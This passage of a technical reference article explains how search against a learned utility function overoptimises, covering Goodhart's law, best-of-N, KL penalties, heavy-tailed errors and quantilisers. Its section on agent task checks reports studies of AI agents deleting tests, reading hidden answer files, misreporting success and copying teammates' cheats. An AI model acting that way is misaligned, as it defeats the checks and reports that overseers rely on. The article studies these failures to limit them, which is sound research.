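# Safe optimisation against an imperfect learned utility function

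## Searching with a learned utility function

Safe optimisation against an imperfect learned utility function is a problem in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers often want a system to find good plans but can't write down what makes a plan good. So they train a model, the learned utility function, to score plans, and the system searches for a plan with a high score. The model makes mistakes, and a search that favours high scores also favours plans the model has scored too high, more so the harder it searches. Researchers study how to limit the search so that it still finds good plans, and what has to be true for a given limit to work.

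A plan is anything a system could output or carry out, such as an answer to a question, a computer program or a series of robot movements. Its true utility, V, is how good it is by the standard the designers care about, and the system cannot observe V directly. Its learned utility, U, is the score it gets from a trained model, which researchers call the evaluator or the proxy. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the evaluator overrates the plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the same relation as U = V + X.

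Plans come from a base distribution, such as the behaviour of people doing the task or the output of a language model not yet tuned for high scores. Designers trust the evaluator to be accurate on average over this distribution, because they trained and tested it on such plans, but it can still make enormous errors on a few of them.

A search is any procedure that uses U to prefer some plans to others. The simplest is best-of-N, which draws N plans from the base distribution, scores each one, and keeps the plan with the highest score (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). Another kind, reinforcement learning, adjusts the plan-producing model step by step so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Best-of-N is easier to reason about because a single number, N, sets how hard it searches.

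### Learning utility from comparisons

Most evaluators for language models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that a judge prefers answer i to answer j with probability

exp(U_i) / (exp(U_i) + exp(U_j)).

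A lead of one point means the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that only differences in score are meaningful here, because adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any predicted choice. The evaluator is often a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

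Errors arise when the evaluator mispredicts the judges or when the judges misjudge the answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons of the same sort help reduce mispredictions, but they can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making.

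### Why the winner disappoints

Even if the evaluator's overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly, the plan that wins a search will tend to be worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and an executive takes the top one. In their illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of three errors, so the chosen option's value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2.

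When plans do differ in quality, a high score carries real information as well as error. Let V and X be independent standard normal variables. Given that a plan scored U = u, the probability density of its true utility v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(u − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − u/2)²) · exp(−u²/4).

The last factor doesn't involve v. The rest is a normal curve centred on u/2 with variance 1/2, so **E[V | U] = U/2**. This also follows from symmetry, since V and X have the same distribution and add up to U, so each accounts for half of it on average. If their variances differ, the split is uneven. For normal variables with mean zero, Gao and colleagues give the expected true utility as U times Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

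This gives exact figures for best-of-N. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's average score is √2 m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. For N = 10, m_N is 1.54, so the winner's score averages 2.18 and its true value averages 1.09. Further search brings smaller and smaller gains, since m_N never exceeds √(2 log N), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N.

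Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that shrinks each estimate towards its prior mean before a plan is chosen, and shrinks noisier estimates more. If all the estimates are equally noisy, this corrects the predicted utility without changing which plan is chosen. If some are noisier than others, it can change the choice. For example, suppose true utilities have mean 0 and variance 1, and one plan scores 3 with error variance 1 while another scores 4 with error variance 4. The corrected values are 1.5 and 0.8, so the plan with the lower score has the higher expected utility. The correction is only as good as one's knowledge of the errors, and it assumes that they behave like noise.

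### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one of a larger group of failures described by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

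Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for high U also selects for high error X. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, because under normal noise the plan with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation.

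In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches plans unlike those the evaluator was trained on, where the relation between U and V seen in training no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the evaluator may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and a hard search will then return very long answers to questions that needed only a sentence. Accuracy on ordinary data does not prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which an accurate, calibrated model recommends a treatment whose predicted outcome is close to the best attainable but whose actual outcome is zero.

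Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the register, but this doesn't help the students learn.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. In a search over plans, the second agent could be the AI system that writes the plans, if it knows how the evaluator will score them. Gao and colleagues judged the GPT-3-era models in their experiments too weak to behave this way and cautioned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

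### One bad plan in ten thousand

A small change to the normal model makes search harmful. In the changed model, V and X are still standard normal for nearly all plans, but one plan in 10,000 has U = 20 and V = −100.

On the base distribution this flaw barely registers. It lowers average true utility by 0.01 and raises the average error by 0.012. Someone who inspected 1,000 random plans would miss it nine times out of ten. But a score of 20 lies 14 standard deviations above the mean of the ordinary plans, so a flawed plan wins whenever one turns up among the N. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9999^N, and the expected true utility of the winner is

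0.9999^N · m_N/√2 − 100 · (1 − 0.9999^N).

| N | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Mean U of the winner | Mean V without the flaw | Mean V with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.19 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.3% | 2.94 | 1.44 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.71 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.05 | 2.29 | −7.4 |

With ordinary noise alone, every extra draw helps a little, even though the winner is always worth only half its score. With the flaw, true utility peaks at about N = 30, then falls until the flawed plan wins nearly every time. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds about half a point to the value of an ordinary winner but loses 8.5 points because the flawed plan wins more often. Mean U rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the scores sees steady progress. Bayesian shrinkage based on the normal model doesn't help, because it cuts the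 flawed plan's score from 20 to 10, which is still higher than any other plan's.

Researchers use "overoptimisation" for the stretch in which U keeps rising while V falls. They call behaviour that scores well on U but badly on V "reward hacking", though formal definitions of that term differ.

Gao and colleagues produced the same kind of curve with real neural networks. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large evaluator with 6 billion parameters in place of V. They trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large one's labels for pairs of answers, and used these as U. Then they ran best-of-N against the small evaluators and scored the winners with the large one. As N grew, true utility rose and later fell. A formula they fitted to the curve up to N = 1,000 also predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Regressional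 Goodhart with normal noise can't produce a fall, so they attributed most of the decline to the extremal form. A single flawed plan is a crude model of the extremal form. When large errors come in all sizes, the result of a search depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Heavy-tailed errors, which become rarer slowly, are the dangerous kind.

### Measuring how far a search has moved

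Since the evaluator is trustworthy on the base distribution, it's natural to ask how far a search has moved away from it. Write B for the base distribution and P for the distribution of plans that come out of the search. KL divergence is the average, over P, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(P‖B) = Σ P · log(P/B).

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus one:

χ²(P‖B) = Σ P · (P/B − 1).

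Both are zero when P and B are the same. They differ for rare plans, for example in a world with three plans and two possible searches.

| | Base distribution | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common plan | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Less common plan | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Rare plan | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared divergence | | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Search A shifts a lot of probability between two familiar plans. Search B leaves those mostly alone and makes the rare plan ten times likelier. Search B is closer than A to the base distribution by KL divergence, but more than twice as far from it by chi-squared. This difference between the measures grows as the rare plan's base probability falls. If that base probability were 0.0001 and Search B still raised the plan's probability to 0.1, the plan's term in the KL sum would go from 0.23 to 0.69, while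 its P²/B term in the chi-squared sum would go from 1 to 100.

If no two plans tie, the KL divergence of best-of-N from its base distribution is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 at N = 10 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. The chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is 4.3 at N = 10 and 499 at N = 1,000. This hundredfold increase in N multiplies the KL divergence by about 4 and the chi-squared divergence by nearly 120. In the running example, taking 1,000 draws makes the flawed plan about 950 times likelier than it is under the base distribution.

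### A better evaluator, or less search

Building a better evaluator helps, up to a point. If 90% of the variance in scores reflected true utility, instead of half, the highest-scoring of ten ordinary plans would be worth 1.46 instead of 1.09, and the evaluator would overrate it by only 0.16. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula for this overestimate as the standard deviation of the error, times the square root of the unreliable share of the variance, times m_N. Gao and colleagues found that larger evaluators and more comparisons both led to higher true utility, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their evaluators did hardly better than chance.

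A larger test set gives a more accurate score but requires a lot of labelled data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version did best on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, sixteen times as many, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. True gains grew with the test set on a question-classification task but not on grade-school mathematics, so the extra data didn't reliably produce better instructions.

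Adding more evaluators takes fewer resources, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

Average accuracy is also the wrong target for an evaluator. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the evaluator's precision among its very highest scores, whatever its precision elsewhere. Evaluators are usually tested on ranking accuracy, the share of pairs they put in the right order. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, object that this test treats all wrong rankings as equally harmful. In the running example, the evaluator ranks 75% of ordinary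 pairs correctly, and the flaw lowers that figure by less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone inspecting plans at random would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw.

Searching less needs no new labels and saves computation, but it misses good plans. In the running example, stopping at N = 30 yields a true utility of 1.14, while a search of the same size guided by V would yield about 2.04. Moreover, 30 is the best N only for that flaw. If the bad plan had V = −1,000, the best N would be 4, for a true utility of 0.33.

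In practice, the best stopping point can be just as low. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests, then checked the passing programs with a more thorough set. When they penalised wrong programs that had passed the first tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Part of the reason is that harder problems take more attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about mathematical answers, which are more likely to be false positives if they pass only after many attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and the checker passes every correct answer and one in 100 wrong answers, then about ten in eleven passing answers are wrong.

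Limiting N is a crude restraint, because best-of-N still takes the top-scoring plan from its sample. Quantilisers restrain the selection itself by picking at random from a top fraction of the base distribution. With either method, someone has to set the limit. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where true utility starts to fall the hacking threshold. Their procedure for finding it, HedgeTune, requires a sample of plans with both learned and true scores. The designers would have to obtain those true scores, which were scarce enough that they trained an evaluator in the first place.

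## How the shape of the errors decides what search finds

The damage a hard search does depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors and on which plans it makes them. The error's tail, P(X > x), measures this frequency as the share of plans that the evaluator overrates by more than x.

### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues call an error X heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(ax) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every a > 0. Otherwise the error is light-tailed. Normal errors are light-tailed, and with a standard deviation of 1 they exceed 10 about once in 10²³ plans. Errors whose tail follows the power law 1/x³ are heavy-tailed, and they exceed 10 once in 1,000 plans and 20 once in 8,000.

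When V is normal, normal error with the same variance accounts for half of a high score on average, while heavy-tailed error usually accounts for nearly all of a very high score. So a very high score can be strong or very weak evidence that a plan is good, depending on the distribution of the error. The table gives a plan's expected true utility at a given score when V is standard normal and independent of the error.

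| Score U | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The normal error has standard deviation 1. The Laplace error has scale 1 and an exponential tail, which puts it at the edge of the light-tailed class. The Student's t error has three degrees of freedom and is heavy-tailed, with a tail that shrinks like 1/x³. The three evaluators are about equally useful at a score of 2, but at 100 the plan chosen using the Student's t evaluator is worth barely more than a random one.

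Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N follows the same pattern when true utility is bounded above and below and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the winner's true utility rises to the top of its range under normal errors, plateaus under Laplace errors, and returns to the average of the base distribution under power-law errors. The return can be slow. In their simulations with Student's t errors, true utility peaked and declined before N = 512 when the errors had six degrees of freedom or fewer. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies an eventual fall.

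### What a KL limit lets through

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually subtract a penalty, β · KL(P‖B), from the average score to keep the model close to the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, and they call the failure catastrophic Goodhart. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy (a way of producing plans) reaches the score within the limit but is no better in true utility than the base model.

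Their proof constructs the policy. Suppose the average score on the base distribution is zero. Pick a target c and a much larger threshold t. Raise the total probability of all plans that score above t to c/t, and scale the other plans down to make room. The favoured plans all score more than t, so they add at least (c/t) · t = c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

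With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. Raising t therefore drives the penalty to zero while the average score stays at or above c. The next table gives results for c = 10 and three different tails of the score distribution.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL cost, tail 1/t³ | KL cost, exponential tail | KL cost, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
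| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

Every entry raises the average score by 10 to 15 points. With the power-law tail, the way to do this with the least KL divergence is to produce an absurdly overrated plan once in 10,000 times and behave normally otherwise. True utility hardly changes, because a small KL divergence can shift the mean of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. The chi-squared divergence of these power-law moves rises with t, from about 10,000 to 10 million. Language models can implement this strategy, since a model that writes one token at a time can produce any reweighting of finished texts.

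The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought that under an ordinary penalty the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, possibly with real gains in V. They were more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, because a model can then raise its average score by making its rare hacks more extreme and stay at the target by letting the quality of its normal answers slip. Capping the score would remove the heavy tail but can introduce other errors. If a stock-trading system's reward is capped, the system has no incentive to pursue gains beyond the cap, and a floor would likewise remove its incentive to limit losses beyond the floor.

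Light-tailed errors do much less harm if they are independent of V. The policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor splits into e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the policy reweights true utility just as it would if the evaluator made no errors. If V is standard normal, its mean moves from 0 to 1/β, so halving the penalty weight β doubles the mean true utility.

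Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, as long as V is light-tailed and has no upper limit, but it requires error tails that fall faster than every exponential. With the Laplace error of the first table, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so no best policy exists. For β above 1, the mean of V stays below 1.

Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast between light and heavy tails outside the KL setting, in a system that picks at random among base plans scoring above a threshold t. If the error X is heavy-tailed and the tail of true utility V is sufficiently lighter, expected true utility returns to the base average as t rises. If the tail of X falls faster than every exponential, expected true utility rises without limit.

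### When the error depends on quality

Independence is a strong assumption that can easily fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility V is standard normal and the evaluator scores a plan exactly whenever V lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range it adds normal noise with variance 4. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but mediocre plans with lucky errors are far more common than excellent plans, so they make up most of the top scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true utility of plans scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better plans within the noisy range need less luck to pass the threshold. With either limit, searching harder eventually stops increasing true utility.

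Gui and colleagues proved that when an evaluator's errors are normally distributed and have their largest variance on the worst plans, best-of-N ends up choosing those plans. In one simulated case, this happened even though the evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

The flawed plan in the running example is another failure of this kind. It has V = −100 and a huge error of 120, even though the error distribution is formally light-tailed. Independent heavy-tailed error can at worst reduce the search result to the quality of a random plan, whereas error concentrated on bad plans can make it much worse.

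### Measuring the tails of real evaluators

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which evaluate language models' answers. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

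Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so an adversarial search was also used to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02. Best-of-N would reach that KL divergence at N of about 1.7 million.

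That was encouraging in 2024, but the evidence is limited. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the measurements are of U, whose tail is only indirect evidence about the tail of X. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that it is hard to tell whether the error is independent of the goal, and hard to draw enough samples to estimate the error's tail.

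Gui and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using questions with checkable answers, so that they knew V. For continuous scores, the expected true utility of best-of-N is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true utility of plans at quantile u of the score. The weight N u^(N−1) piles up near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. If Q never turns down, neither does best-of-N.

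They applied this to 65 pairs of tasks and learned reward models and found few failures, all in code generation. But the public data had only 32 answers per prompt, and a defect in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N is near 1,000. They also scored 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the four showed a clear decline in accuracy. When one model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by six percentage points by N = 256. The drop almost disappeared when they replaced the missing question with a placeholder, so the unusual input format probably contributed to it.

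Whether the errors are heavy-tailed also depends on the optimiser. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that altered the scores directly or attacked the reward model with chosen token sequences. In both settings, a penalty that more strongly discourages boosting rare plans kept learned and true utility closer together than a KL penalty did. Light-tailed errors on ordinary answers are therefore weak evidence about the errors an optimiser will find if it can search for the evaluator's mistakes.

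### The overoptimisation curves

In experiments by Gao and colleagues in 2022, true utility fell, which is hard to reconcile with error that is both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspected that error and quality were dependent, though they allowed that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and set the base model's average utility to zero. With their 6-billion-parameter model standing in for V, true utility followed

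V = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

V = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty weight. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where V = α²/(4β), and returns to the base level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues interpreted α as the gain left after regressional Goodhart and attributed most of β to extremal Goodhart. Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so their curves started to fall at a larger d.

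Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to get a comparable result, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, ending optimisation sooner without raising the true utility available at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also estimated the effect of replacing the evaluator with a freshly trained one at regular intervals. If the constants stayed the same, splitting a run into k stages would add β · d · log k to the final true utility.

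*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends this work to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate evaluator. These models also overoptimised, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

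Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that true utilities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL allowance of K, the gain over the base model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because comparisons carry information only about the answers in them. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and even the best of those is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average.

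Tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter model as V, evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. The peak gain grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest evaluators. Both grow slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The rule also suggests how hard to search. K should grow with log(pM), which for best-of-N means raising N roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The rule sets an upper limit on the gain but does not guarantee against a loss.

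### Errors that help training

An evaluator's mistakes don't all do harm, and whether one does depends on how the system searches. Shang and colleagues worked this out for policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their model, each plan has an adjustable number, its logit, which sets its probability. Training changes the logit at a rate of

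(the plan's probability) × (its score − the current average score).

A common plan that is slightly better than average can therefore gain probability faster than a rare plan that is much better. In one of their examples, the best plan has V = 1, a mediocre plan has V = 0.8 and every other plan has V = −1. If the model starts with a probability of 0.01 on the best plan and 0.2 on the mediocre one, the average score under an accurate evaluator is −0.62. The best plan's logit then grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre plan's at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The mediocre plan soon has most of the probability. By then the best plan is only 0.2 above average and less likely than at the start, so progress towards it almost stops.

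Suppose the evaluator mistakenly gives the mediocre plan −1. The mediocre plan no longer gains, and the best plan starts growing at once. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best plan starts out rare enough. The same error would hurt best-of-N. With ten draws, there is an 81% chance that the sample contains the mediocre plan but not the best one, and the evaluator then couldn't distinguish the mediocre plan from the bad ones.

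Other errors make little difference to training. A plan that scores below the initial average generally won't gain probability, even if its score is wrong. Errors on very improbable plans barely matter in a short enough training run, because a plan's probability changes at a rate proportional to its current value. Best-of-N has no such protection, as the flawed plan in the running example shows.

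These results come from a simplified model with exact gradients and a single prompt, but Shang and colleagues found related effects in real training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to write answers that met two constraints. When one constraint was much easier to meet at first, giving half credit for each could leave the model stuck meeting only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it to meet both.

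They also trained four language models against each of 13 evaluators and found that the evaluators' ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with the resulting gains. A modified accuracy measure, which ignores misranked answers that score below the model's average, usually correlated better with the gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Ranking accuracy is still useful for predicting where a cap on N would help. On real data, it did so about as well as a statistic that Gui and colleagues designed, which uses only the true utility of the highest-scoring answers. Their statistic also indicates which values of N are risky, but it requires true scores for a sample of answers.

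### Checks that agents can exploit

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, are often scored by a task check instead of a learned utility function. The check might run unit tests on a program or compare the agent's answer with a hidden string. People write these checks, so the errors come from gaps in the rules rather than from noisy training data. Unlike a plan that an evaluator only reads, an agent can also act on the check itself, for example by deleting a test or finding the file that contains the answer.

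If a check sets U to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and V is measured on the same scale, the error can't exceed 1 and so can't be heavy-tailed. This bound offers little protection, because a cheated pass gets U = 1 even though V is low.

Current agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan runs 20 models through 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports much higher rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using.

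Small differences between the leading models mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates are for single attempts by an agent. Choosing the best-scoring of many attempts could make cheated passes more common among those chosen.

Cheating is more common in some settings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

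The UK's AI Security Institute also found that every model it analysed tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tasks (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which the institute attributes to differences in training.

Agents can learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

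The problem looks milder in ordinary use, though the behaviour measured is somewhat different. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misreported success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert.

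## Quantilisers

Designers rarely know how heavy-tailed an evaluator's errors are or which plans it overrates. A quantiliser limits the damage without that knowledge. It picks a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, so no plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it was under the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes it as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for a plan that is good enough.

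### How a quantiliser chooses

A q-quantiliser, with q between 0 and 1, ranks all plans by U. It goes down the list until the plans it has passed hold a share q of the base distribution's probability, then samples one of them in proportion to their base probabilities. If t is the score at which the running total reaches q, the chance of choosing plan a is

Q(a) = B(a)/q if U(a) > t, and

Q(a) = 0 if U(a) < t.

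Plans that score exactly t share whatever probability remains. The table shows a case with five plans and q = 0.2.

| Plan | Score U | Base probability | Maximiser | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The quantiliser roughly doubles the average score, from 2.18 to 4.40. If plan A's score is wrong, a maximiser still picks plan A every time, while the quantiliser picks it one time in ten. With q = 1, a quantiliser samples from the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser over the plans that the base distribution can produce.

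A system can do this without the full list of plans by drawing M plans from the base distribution, keeping the k with the highest scores, and choosing one of those at random. Each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being the final choice, and plan a is drawn M · B(a) times on average, so the probability of choosing a can't exceed (M/k) · B(a). This is the quantiliser's cap with q = k/M. Best-of-N is the case where M = N and k = 1, so it is roughly a quantiliser with q = 1/N.

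### The guarantee and its proof

Let C be a hidden cost, meaning some harm that the evaluator's score leaves out. It can be any function of the plan as long as it is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most B(a)/q for every plan,

E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q) · C(a) = E_B[C]/q.

If the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is C̄, a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of that distribution has an expected hidden cost of at most C̄/q. This limit is 10C̄ for the top 10% and 100C̄ for the top 1%.

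To turn this into a statement about true utility, let C be the amount by which the evaluator overrates a plan, or zero if it underrates it. Then V is at least U − C, and

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − E_B[C]/q.

The proof assumes that the hidden cost is never negative and has a finite average. It makes no other assumption about the error's tail and doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. The guarantee therefore holds even if the hidden cost has no upper limit, although one reply to a 2022 forum post on quantilisers asserts otherwise.

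A quantiliser caps the ratio between its distribution and the base distribution, which rules out the strategy that defeats a KL penalty. When errors in the learned utility function have a power-law tail, the policy that Kwa and colleagues constructed can make the most overrated plans ten million times more likely while adding very little KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times more likely.

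The cap limits harm, but it doesn't guarantee any benefit from the search. Kwa and colleagues' result about sampling above a score threshold also applies to quantilisers, so when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, a very selective quantiliser does no better than imitation.

### Why no other rule scores higher

The q-quantiliser has the highest expected score of all selection rules whose expected cost never exceeds 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

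If a cost is zero for every plan except one, a, the requirement limits the probability of choosing a to at most B(a)/q. Any plan could be the costly one, so the same limit applies to all of them. The best rule within these limits gives the top-scoring plan its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

The result is equivalent to a game against an adversary who knows the selection rule and can put the hidden cost anywhere, as long as its average over the base distribution stays fixed. Designers who know more than that average may be able to do better. In the running example, where one plan in 10,000 has U = 20 and V = −100, a designer who knew that scores above 10 were always errors could discard those plans and lose almost nothing. An ordinary quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring plans because nothing in its assumptions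 makes them more suspect than others.

The theorem is also about the learned utility U. A quantiliser achieves the highest U for a given limit on cost, but a different rule with the same limit can achieve a higher V.

### Quantilising the running example

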